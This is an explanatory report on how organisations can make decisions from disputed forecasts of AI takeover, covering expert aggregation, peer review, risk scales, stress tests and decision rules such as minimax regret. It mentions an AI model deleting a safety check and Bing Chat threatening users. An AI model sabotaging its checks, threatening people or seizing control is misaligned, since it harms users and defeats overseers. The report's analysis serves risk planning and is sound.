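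Averaging experts' estimates for each link separately can produce an overall risk that none of them believes. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that progress accelerates to superintelligence and a 10% chance that the resulting systems could then take control, while another gives 10% and 90%. If both experts treat the other links as certain, each puts the overall risk at 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Averaging the links first gives 50% for both links and an overall risk of 25%. The facilitator should multiply each expert's own numbers before combining results across experts.

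The board should therefore receive each expert's estimate for each step in the forecast, with reasons, alongside any average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values, because decision-makers need to know this more than they need consensus. For example, the board might commission a study to help settle a factual dispute about how long a power station can run without staff, but no study could settle whether a 1% risk is tolerable.

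Sometimes the disagreement makes no difference to the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that models with very different estimates of damage may still produce the same ranking of precautions. Several sceptics in the institute's experiment regarded their own low estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A facilitator can check for this by asking the experts to rank the organisation's options as well as estimate the probability.

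## Peer review and the other standards planners use

An expert panel takes time to organise, so many boards first ask whether a forecast has passed peer review. Almost none of the takeover forecasts has, and neither has most of the published criticism of them. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists, emergency planners and banks also have to use claims that no journal has reviewed, and they have written rules for doing so.

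### What peer review checks

A journal editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, who judge whether the method suits the question, whether the authors know the earlier research and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They seldom rerun the analysis.

Peer reviewers' verdicts vary a lot. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). If each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, roughly the real acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got a similar result.

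Reviewers also miss errors. For a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine. If three such reviewers missed errors independently, they would together miss more than a third of them.

A paper can also be free of obvious errors and still be wrong. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on its attempt to repeat 100 published psychology studies. It found statistically significant effects in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

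Peer review would probably still have improved *AI 2027*. A competent referee could have raised titotal's main objections before publication rather than two months later, when the scenario had already reached a large audience.

The delay in journal publication is harder to accept. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found in 2013 that papers took an average of nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. The AI Futures Project published its first models in April 2025 and replaced them in December. Even with chemistry's nine-month delay, a journal would have published the first models after the project had replaced them.

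Reviewers can certify only the method behind a forecast. The referees for Grace and colleagues' survey could check whom the researchers contacted and how they combined the answers, but they had no way to check whether machines will be able to do every task by 2047. The survey also produced a puzzling gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations, but that was no reason to reject the paper, because the paper accurately reported what people had answered.

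A referee reviewing a forecasting model can confirm that the equations match the description and that the dates follow from the inputs. The dates are still guesses after review if an important input is an educated guess.

People come to trust forecasts mainly by comparing them with what happens afterwards. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Journals had accepted both projections that passed this test and projections that failed it.

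### Substitutes for peer review

Open code lets anyone rerun a forecast with different inputs, and most of the serious criticism of the AI 2027 models depended on it. But errors are found only if someone checks the code, and eight months passed before the authors disclosed the bug in their simulation. Published code may also fail to run. In 2022, Ana Trisovic and colleagues reported that 74% of the more than 9,000 files of statistical code they tried, which researchers had deposited in a Harvard archive, failed at the first attempt.

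Paying people to find errors gives them a reason to look. The AI Futures Project paid titotal for finding errors, and since 2024 the University of Bern has run a programme that pays specialists to check published papers and pays them more if they find mistakes. This works best for clear mistakes. No referee could have settled titotal's dispute with Lifland over superexponential growth in order to decide whether to pay.

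Outside replication can test a forecast's assumptions as well as its arithmetic. Thomas Kwa's simpler model, for example, did not use the disputed time-horizon curve. However, Kwa and the AI Futures Project relied on similar beliefs about the pace of software progress, so an error in those beliefs could affect both models.

Institutional review can include more people and record their disagreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, sends its drafts to experts and governments. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2018), two to four review editors per chapter make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. This suits a contested subject better than journal review does, because reviewers and authors don't have to settle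 which view is right before publication.

Institutional review is slow, though. The IPCC (2026) scheduled nearly eight weeks, from 10 August to 2 October, for experts to comment on the first draft of its next report on climate physics, and that was only the first of several review stages. Institutional review also lets errors through. The IPCC's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the campaign group WWF, and the panel disowned the claim in 2010. According to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, the panel tightened its rules in 2011 but still let authors use literature without peer review, with extra responsibility for assessing it.

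The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 100 independent experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and its writers had full discretion over the content.

None of these methods covers evidence that companies keep private. An outside evaluator can examine that evidence only with access, such as METR had at Anthropic, and readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement of whatever the company redacts.

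### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London released a report on COVID-19 without journal peer review. Its model simulated infections between individual people at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The team had adapted it from a pandemic flu model, versions of which were published in *Nature* in 2005 and 2006. Reviewers had therefore examined earlier versions of the model, but not the new inputs or results.

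The report compared three courses of action:

| Policy | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No restrictions and no change in people's behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining households and shielding older people | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: distancing by the whole population and other measures, whenever needed until a vaccine arrived | fewer than 50,000 over two years |

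The first projection for the United States was 2.2 million deaths. Even with mitigation, British demand for intensive care would have reached about eight times capacity. Ferguson's team concluded that suppression was the only viable policy, but warned that it would cause enormous social and economic harm.

That same day, Boris Johnson asked people in Britain to avoid unnecessary contact, and the White House issued distancing guidelines. Britain's full lockdown began on 23 March. The report influenced both governments, but it was not the only cause. British advisers had already seen similar results from other universities, and reports from Italian hospitals had raised estimates of how many patients would need intensive care.

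Ferguson then disclosed that the program was thousands of lines of undocumented code written more than 13 years earlier. His team released a cleaned-up version in late April, after software engineers helped reorganise it. Some readers found that the program could give different results when run twice from the same random seed. This defect makes bugs harder to find, but it matters less for results averaged over many runs.

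Separate questions were addressed by three later checks. In one, Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the public version and got numbers mostly within 5% of the report's. This confirmed where the figures came from, but not that they were realistic.

Wouter Edeling and colleagues then varied the model's inputs. They reported in 2021 that 19 of its 940 parameters had most of the influence, and that uncertainty in the inputs could grow by up to 300% in the outputs. The report had tested only a few values for how infectious the virus was, far too few to show how uncertain the predicted death tolls were.

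Ken Rice and colleagues compared the model with the actual epidemic. They concluded in the *BMJ* in October 2020 that it would have forecast the first wave well if it had assumed that each infected person initially passed the virus to about 3.5 others. The report had used a central figure of 2.4 and a range of 2.0 to 2.6, so the code was sound enough, but an important input was too low.

Ferguson's team projected 510,000 deaths if there were no restrictions and no spontaneous change in behaviour, and called those conditions unlikely. The conditions never occurred, so nobody can check the projection against the actual death toll, though people still cite it as a failed prediction. Critics can fairly object that a toll with no behavioural change was a poor baseline for judging what lockdowns achieved, because people were already staying at home before governments ordered them to.

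The projections of deaths under suppression are easier to compare with events, and they were much too low. By January 2022, more than 150,000 people in the UK had died within 28 days of a positive test, over three times the report's highest figure. Britain had not followed the modelled policy exactly, and more infectious variants had appeared. The warning that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals has held up better than the estimate of how many people suppression would save.

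This precedent supports using unreviewed work when a decision can't wait for peer review. It gives less support to takeover probabilities, because epidemiologists could learn from past epidemics and correct their inputs with new death counts every day. Forecasters of AI research can also correct their inputs as new measurements arrive, but no comparable data exist for the chance that a superintelligent AI would disobey, or that people would fail to stop it.

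### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts often have to judge what a foreign leader will do next week, and no journal could review such a judgement in time. They work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203. It separates *likelihood*, the chance that an event will happen, from *confidence*, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

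The difference matters because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. A 10% chance of flooding might come from a century of river records, while a 10% chance of takeover comes from one person's judgement. Both are "very unlikely" on the directive's scale, but one good new piece of evidence should change the takeover estimate much more than the flood estimate.

Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They must also state the assumptions an argument depends on and explain what follows if these are wrong. They have to assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, list indicators that would change the judgement. An analyst covering the AI Futures Project's forecast would have to state near the top that it assumes nobody deliberately slows development much.

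In practice, confidence levels have been so poorly defined that they confused both analysts and readers, according to a 2019 paper that officials released five years later (National Intelligence University, 2024). Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. A 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, included confidence levels without explaining them. The university also doubted that anyone can fully separate confidence from likelihood, giving the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this is low. An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official framework.

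Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then express their confidence in words, but should give a probability only if that confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report just those ratings. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

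Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to rate a conditional finding separately from its condition. This would work well for the five links in the takeover argument. An author could report medium evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and limited evidence about the goals of superintelligent systems, without averaging the two into one vague statement about takeover. However, Janzwood reports in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found the rating system was applied inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and that the differences between the system's scales remained unclear.

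Verbal scales can also mislead someone who moves between institutions. The UK government scores likelihood from 1 to 5 in its *National Risk Register*, and its scale compares with the other two as follows:

| Probability | US intelligence | IPCC | UK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no term | exceptionally unlikely | 1 |
| 3% | almost no chance | very unlikely | 3 |
| 10% | very unlikely | very unlikely (upper limit) | 4 |
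| 30% | unlikely | unlikely | 5 |
| 50% | roughly even chance | about as likely as not | 5 |

An intelligence analyst or a climate scientist would call a 30% risk "unlikely", but a British emergency planner would give it the highest likelihood score. The US scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for the 0.12% that sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. A board should therefore ask for the numerical probability and the period it covers, as well as the verbal description.

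### Worst cases and stress tests

Emergency planners can prepare for a bad outcome without knowing which outcome is most likely. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a *reasonable worst-case scenario* as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local areas challenge each scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, warns that such a scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

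Planners using this method must still choose a worst case that is challenging but plausible and support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, according to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A takeover has no precedent, and there is little evidence for its later steps. A sudden loss of the ministry's main AI supplier would meet this standard much more easily, since companies have withdrawn products and governments have restricted them before.

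Planners who rely on precedent can underestimate new risks. The UK's 2017 National Risk Register allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths in its pandemic flu scenario. Its scenario for other new infectious diseases, the category that COVID-19 fell into, drew on outbreaks such as SARS and allowed for only about 100. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and consider a wider range of scenarios.

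A risk's score in the register also depends on the period planners use, which is two years for malicious risks and five for others. If the yearly chance of a takeover stayed at 10%, the chance over five years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which scores 5. At 0.1% a year, it would be 0.5%, which scores 2. Officials would have to decide whether an AI that seizes power is a malicious risk or an accident. Classing it as malicious would lower the score for the 10% estimate from 5 to 4 because the period is shorter.

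So far they have avoided this by treating AI mainly as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that wears down security or the economy. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses workshops and scenarios, on the grounds that probabilistic methods are less effective for them. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed this treatment in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to an MP who had asked whether the next national register would cover loss of control. He added that the technology department's own AI risk register already included such scenarios.

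The chronic category suits slow changes in work or security but fits a fast takeoff badly, because that could cause an emergency within months. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* partly fills the gap by giving departments several scenarios to test their policies against. The scenarios range from slower-than-expected progress to a takeoff with "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

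Bank regulators estimate what a bad scenario would cost. In 2025, the US Federal Reserve tested 22 large banks against a hypothetical recession, without forecasting that recession or needing a probability for it. In the scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The Federal Reserve projected that the banks would lose more than $550 billion in total, but that all 22 would stay above their minimum capital requirements.

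A company could use this approach to ask how many weeks it could operate if its AI supplier shut down, or whether it could afford its lease if AI halved the staff it needed. But the Federal Reserve can take the severity of its scenario from past recessions and calculate losses from loan records, and nobody can do either for a takeover. An organisation that tests itself against human extinction will fail without learning which part of its plan to change.

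### Effective challenge

Banks also rely on models that could be wrong, and US regulators have long advised them on how to limit the damage. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the best-known guidance, SR 11-7 from 2011, on 17 April 2026, and two other federal bank regulators adopted the same text. The three regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

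The new text keeps the old one's most useful idea, *effective challenge*. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the people who challenge a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. titotal had the expertise and independence, but could only hope that Lifland and Kokotajlo would respond. A junior analyst in a ministry may understand the AI Futures Model well but lack the authority to stop a minister from quoting its median as a fact.

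Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they need it too urgently for that, they can limit its use, monitor it more closely and tell users about its weaknesses. Where a model depends heavily on expert judgement, they can test that judgement against outcomes. They also look for assumptions and data that several models share. A planner who checked the forecasts of November 2026 in this way would find that many of the methods depended on data from Anthropic.

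The guidance treats outside suppliers' models in much the same way, even when a supplier keeps its code secret. An organisation that uses the AI Futures Model is better placed, because it can inspect the code. The guidance covers complex quantitative methods, so it doesn't apply to one person's judgement, such as Christiano's estimate, or to a ministry's unwritten assumption that AI will change little in ten years. Both still need someone with the authority to challenge them.

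### One estimate under five standards

Christiano's estimate that the chance of an AI takeover or human disempowerment within a year is closer to 10% than to 1% would fare roughly as follows:

| Standard | Rating |
|---|---|
| US intelligence | "Very unlikely", with low confidence stated in a separate sentence |
| IPCC | Limited evidence and low agreement, so no probability or confidence level |
| UK worst case | Catastrophic impact and a likelihood score of at least 4 if planners accept 10%, but weak support from data and precedent |
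| Bank stress test | Usable without a probability, once someone specifies the effects on the organisation |
| Bank model guidance | Outside its scope, and an expert judgement that nobody can yet test against outcomes |

The ratings differ because the institutions need different things. The IPCC reports scientific findings to governments, so it leaves out numbers it cannot support. An intelligence analyst has to give a best judgement even when the evidence is poor, and a bank regulator wants to know whether a bank would survive a crisis. A planner could accept the IPCC's rating as a fair description of the science and still test the organisation against a scenario.

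### How much evidence is enough

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company needs much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

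Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. That is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't remove every value judgement. Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that number.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how such judgements enter earlier in the research. Several groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors about the same trade-off.

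AI evaluators face borderline cases too. When a model deletes a safety check, they must decide whether to record it as sabotage or as a clumsy attempt to finish a task. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic also varied with the assumptions used, and the data did not show which assumptions were right. An evaluator could favour the high estimates for fear of missing a danger, or the low ones for fear of starting a panic.

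In her later work, Douglas argued that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but should never count as evidence. The harm extinction would cause is a reason to act on weaker evidence, but it does not make extinction more likely. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5% but publishes 10%, because a missed warning would be worse than a false alarm. A board that adds its own caution has counted the harm of a missed warning twice. Forecasters should therefore publish their real estimates and leave the board to weigh the consequences when it sets the decision threshold for each measure.

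Requiring peer review also reflects a value judgement. An organisation that ignores every unreviewed forecast will have fewer false alarms but miss more warnings. That may be a sensible trade when it is deciding whether to cancel a building project, but it makes little sense when it is deciding whether to ask a supplier for a continuity plan, which might waste a few days' work if the forecast is wrong.

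### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice, but they have more people to protect and can do harm in more ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

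Some researchers and politicians want a high standard of evidence before governments impose strict rules. Governor Gavin Newsom argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

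Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study harms more when they are easy to measure. A good record can create false security as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986.

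Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They object that the 2024 article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. Both points are good reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, but neither shows that AI is dangerous. The comparison with tobacco also has limits. Research had already linked smoking to cancer while the industry was still asking for proof, whereas much of the evidence that would settle the question of AI takeover does not exist yet.

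Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with AI (for example, by banning a use), from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it (for example, by requiring them to document risks). They accept that a lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban, but argue that it is a reason not to delay process regulation, because the purpose of process regulation is to produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

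Developers may object that the measures are a burden, or that they will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to take some of these measures, and that if stricter rules follow, the new information will have persuaded policymakers to adopt them. The second answer is convincing, but the first is weaker for companies that have promised nothing. Casper and colleagues also call the burden of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it.

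By July 2025, the two camps had moved closer together. Bommasani and others who favour a high standard also warned that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as with tobacco. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and legally protect outside researchers. Most of these measures resemble ones on Casper and colleagues' list. The two camps still disagree about what a government should do if those measures are in place, the evidence remains inconclusive and the next option is a ban or a pause.

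The ministry can apply the distinction between the two kinds of rule to its own decisions. It can require its AI suppliers to report incidents and share the results of outside tests without first deciding whether Christiano is right. Cancelling the new building would be like a ban and would need a stronger case.

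## Choosing when the probability is disputed

How strong a case the ministry needs depends first on what its measures could achieve. If an AI takeover killed everyone, the ministry's contingency plans would make no difference, even if it had predicted the event accurately. Cancelling the new building wouldn't help either, because nobody would be alive to use the money saved.

For most organisations, the useful part of a takeover forecast is what might happen before a takeover, or without one, because they can prepare for it. AI might improve so much in a few months that a new computer system is out of date before staff have learned to use it. Attackers might use AI to shut down the payroll. A government might suddenly restrict the leading models, or the companies that make them might pause development.

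The risk of extinction reduces the expected value of distant benefits, because people may not be alive to receive them. If the yearly risk stayed at 10%, the chance that people would survive to enjoy a benefit due in ten years would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 99%. The UK Treasury's Green Book, a guide to appraising public projects, has long allowed about 1% a year for catastrophes, which gives 90%. A ministry that accepted the 10% figure would favour projects with earlier benefits.

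Unlike most organisations, AI developers and governments can change the odds of a takeover. Most decision rules assume that the choice doesn't affect the probability. Troffaes (2018) calls this act-state independence in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. The assumption is reasonable for a ministry choosing a supplier, but not for a company deciding whether to train a more powerful model.

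### The decision threshold

Suppose the ministry is worried about losing access to its main AI supplier for several months in the coming year. Call the probability of this p and the resulting loss L. A protective measure costs C and would avoid a share r of the loss. The expected cost is

- without the measure: pL
- with the measure: C + p(1 − r)L

The measure is worth taking if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to C < prL, or

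p > C ÷ (rL)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. For a private contingency plan against extinction, r is zero, so no probability can justify the plan.

Three hypothetical measures would each prevent $100 million of losses in a different part of the ministry. A sceptic puts the probability of AI takeover at 0.5%, and a forecaster at 20%.

| Measure | Cost | Threshold | Net benefit if the sceptic is right | Net benefit if the forecaster is right |
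|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse a manual fallback for the payroll | $0.2 million | 0.2% | +$0.3 million | +$19.8 million |
| Keep a second AI supplier under contract | $2 million | 2% | −$1.5 million | +$18 million |
| Rebuild the casework systems to run without AI | $60 million | 60% | −$59.5 million | −$40 million |

The two advisers give estimates that differ by a factor of 40, but both would rehearse the fallback and neither would rebuild the systems. They disagree only about the second supplier. To settle that, the ministry only has to decide whether the true figure is above 2%, not whether 20% is right.

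In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. The threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. For the second supplier, needless protection wastes $2 million and necessary protection saves $98 million, so the threshold is again 2 ÷ (2 + 98) = 2%.

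In the formula, p is the probability of the event that the measure protects against, so a takeover estimate can't simply replace it. The supplier might also fail because of a cyberattack, a government order or bankruptcy. Someone who doubts every takeover forecast but thinks AI companies are hugely overvalued could therefore give a higher p than the forecaster does.

The other inputs need as much scrutiny as p. If the second supplier would also save the ministry $1.6 million a year in losses from ordinary outages, the net cost falls to $0.4 million and the threshold to 0.4%, and the sceptic would agree to the contract. But if both suppliers rent their computers from the same cloud company, the contract might avoid only $10 million of losses. The threshold would then be 20%, and even the forecaster would see no clear advantage in the contract. A loss that would close the organisation also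 does harm beyond its cost in money, which is a reason to accept a lower threshold.

### What it is worth to learn who is right

The ministry could commission research before paying for the second supplier. Suppose it thinks the sceptic and the forecaster are equally likely to be right.

1. Without research, its own probability is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.25%. Signing the contract has an expected net benefit of 10.25 − 2 = $8.25 million.
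2. If it could learn for certain who is right, it would sign only if that was the forecaster. It would have a 50% chance of gaining $18 million and a 50% chance of gaining nothing, which averages $9 million.
3. Knowing who is right is therefore worth 9 − 8.25 = $0.75 million.

This is a small sum for settling such a large disagreement because the research can help only by saving the ministry from wasting $1.5 million, and there is a 50% chance that this money is at stake. The information could be worth more if the ministry initially sided with the sceptic. Its value would peak at about $1.4 million if the ministry gave the forecaster about an 8% chance of being right, which would leave the ministry undecided about the contract.

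Real research is rarely conclusive. Suppose a study identifies the right adviser 80% of the time. If its result supports the sceptic, the ministry should still give the forecaster a 20% chance of being right, which makes p 4.4%. That is above 2%, so the ministry would sign the contract whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing. A study that is right 95% of the time could bring p down to 1.475% and change the decision, but it would be worth only about $0.26 million.

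If the supplier is equally likely to fail at any time of year, each month the ministry waits without protection also costs it $0.85 million on average (10.25 ÷ 12), which is more than even perfect information is worth. The ministry should sign now unless it can get an answer cheaply and within days.

### Rules for choosing without an agreed probability

The sceptic could object that nothing justifies giving the forecaster a 50% chance of being right. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The takeover dispute involves at least the first two. Several decision rules for such cases use the whole disputed range of probabilities or ignore probabilities altogether. A fourth measure, which costs $15 million and would also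 avoid $100 million of losses, shows how these rules differ.

| Rule | $0.2 million | $2 million | $15 million | $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, advisers equally likely to be right | Buy | Buy | Reject | Reject |
| Imprecise probabilities | Buy | Either | Either | Reject |
| Worst-case expected value | Buy | Buy | Buy | Reject |
| Minimax regret over the disputed range | Buy | Buy | Reject | Reject |
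| Minimax cost, ignoring probabilities | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |

Every rule permits the $2 million contract, and all but one require it. The choice of rule matters much more for the $15 million measure.

*Imprecise probabilities* keep the whole range from 0.5% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's argument that a set of probabilities represents a divided committee better than any single number. A common rule for choosing with such a set is *maximality*. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains that under this rule you prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. This represents the dispute accurately, but it permits the ministry to either adopt or reject the two measures on which its advisers disagree.

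That freedom can leave you worse off when you make several decisions. In the encyclopedia's example, from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets on a coin that may be biased. The first wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the second does the reverse. If you know nothing about the coin, maximality lets you refuse each bet as it comes, although accepting both would guarantee a profit of 5. A board could make the same mistake by rejecting one hedge against fast AI progress and, a month later, another against slow progress. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better rule would solve the problem.

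The range also has to exclude some probabilities, because if the ministry starts with everything from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence can never narrow it. In the comments under titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that any range wide enough to cover all plausible beliefs would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and paralyse whoever used it. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends imprecise probabilities, replied that such a range would make both options permissible and give no special status to doing nothing. He is right about the logic, but the board still has to choose one of the two options.

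A planner using *worst-case expected value* calculates each option's expected cost under the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option for which that cost is lowest. Going without protection has its highest expected cost, $20 million, at a probability of 20%, so the ministry would buy any measure that costs less than that. The decision therefore depends on the highest estimate. If the ministry hired a third adviser who said 70%, it would have to buy the $60 million measure as well.

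Troffaes shows another drawback of the worst-case rule with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. You can choose 4 on heads and nothing on tails, nothing on heads and 4 on tails, 3 on heads and 2 on tails, or a guaranteed 2.35. The rule selects the guaranteed 2.35, but whatever the true probability is, one of the other three options has a higher expected value. A board may reasonably accept a lower expected value in return for certainty, but it should know that it is doing so.

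#### Minimax regret

*Regret* is how much more your choice cost than the best available choice would have. If the ministry rejects the $2 million contract and the forecaster is right, its regret is $18 million. If it signs and the sceptic is right, its regret is $1.5 million. A planner using *minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, so they sign the contract. Rejecting the $15 million measure risks a regret of $5 million and buying it risks $14.5 million, so the planner rejects it.

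Dominitz and Manski show that, for a choice like this, the rule amounts to comparing the threshold with the midpoint of the disputed range, which is 10.25% here. This gives the ministry the same answer as trusting the two advisers equally, without requiring it to claim that they are equally credible.

Britain's National Grid has used a version of the minimax regret rule, called "least worst regret", to help choose which network upgrades to start, according to Anderson and Zachary's *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). Economists have also applied the rule to disputes about values. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) covers disagreement about both the climate and how much weight to give future generations.

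Anderson and Zachary also identify several faults. One is that an option nobody picks can change the choice between the others. Suppose an insurer offers the ministry a $25 million policy that pays $220 million if the supplier fails:

| Option | Expected cost at 0.5% | Expected cost at 20% | Maximum regret without the policy on offer | Maximum regret with it on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.5 million | $20 million | $5 million | $19 million |
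| Buy the $15 million measure | $15 million | $15 million | $14.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Buy the policy | $24.4 million | $1 million | – | $23.9 million |

The ministry still turns down the policy, but it now buys the $15 million measure it had rejected, only because the policy was offered. A firm selling that measure would have a good reason to make sure somebody offered such a policy. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game the rule this way when a planner chooses between their projects.

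Judging projects separately can also give a different answer from judging them together. In one example, a project costs 3 in the first scenario, and going without it costs 4 in the second. A planner using minimax regret would approve it. If the planner judges two such projects together, the worst-case cost is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so the planner approves only one.

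Changing the disputed range can also change the decision. If someone credible estimated 40%, the midpoint would rise to 20.25% and the ministry would buy the $15 million measure. Minimax regret can still be useful, since every alternative also has faults. As Anderson and Zachary explain, people who satisfy a set of reasonable-sounding conditions must choose as if they had definite probabilities, so any rule that avoids probabilities will break at least one of those conditions.

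#### Robust decision making

Planners using *robust decision making* start with a plan instead of a probability. They test the plan in a computer model against many possible futures, find out what makes it fail, and improve it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is better decisions, not better predictions. The second-supplier contract fails if p is below 2%, if both suppliers depend on the same cloud company, or if staff need months to switch. The ministry can't control p, but it can require in the contract that the suppliers use different cloud companies, and it can have staff practise switching.

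McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. Suppose the ministry gives the forecaster only a 5% chance of being right. The contract would then lose the ministry about $0.5 million on average, but it would cut the loss in a supplier failure from $100 million to the contract's $2 million cost. Most planners would accept that. The $15 million measure would lose about $13.5 million on average, which hardly seems a small sacrifice, and the $60 million measure would lose far more.

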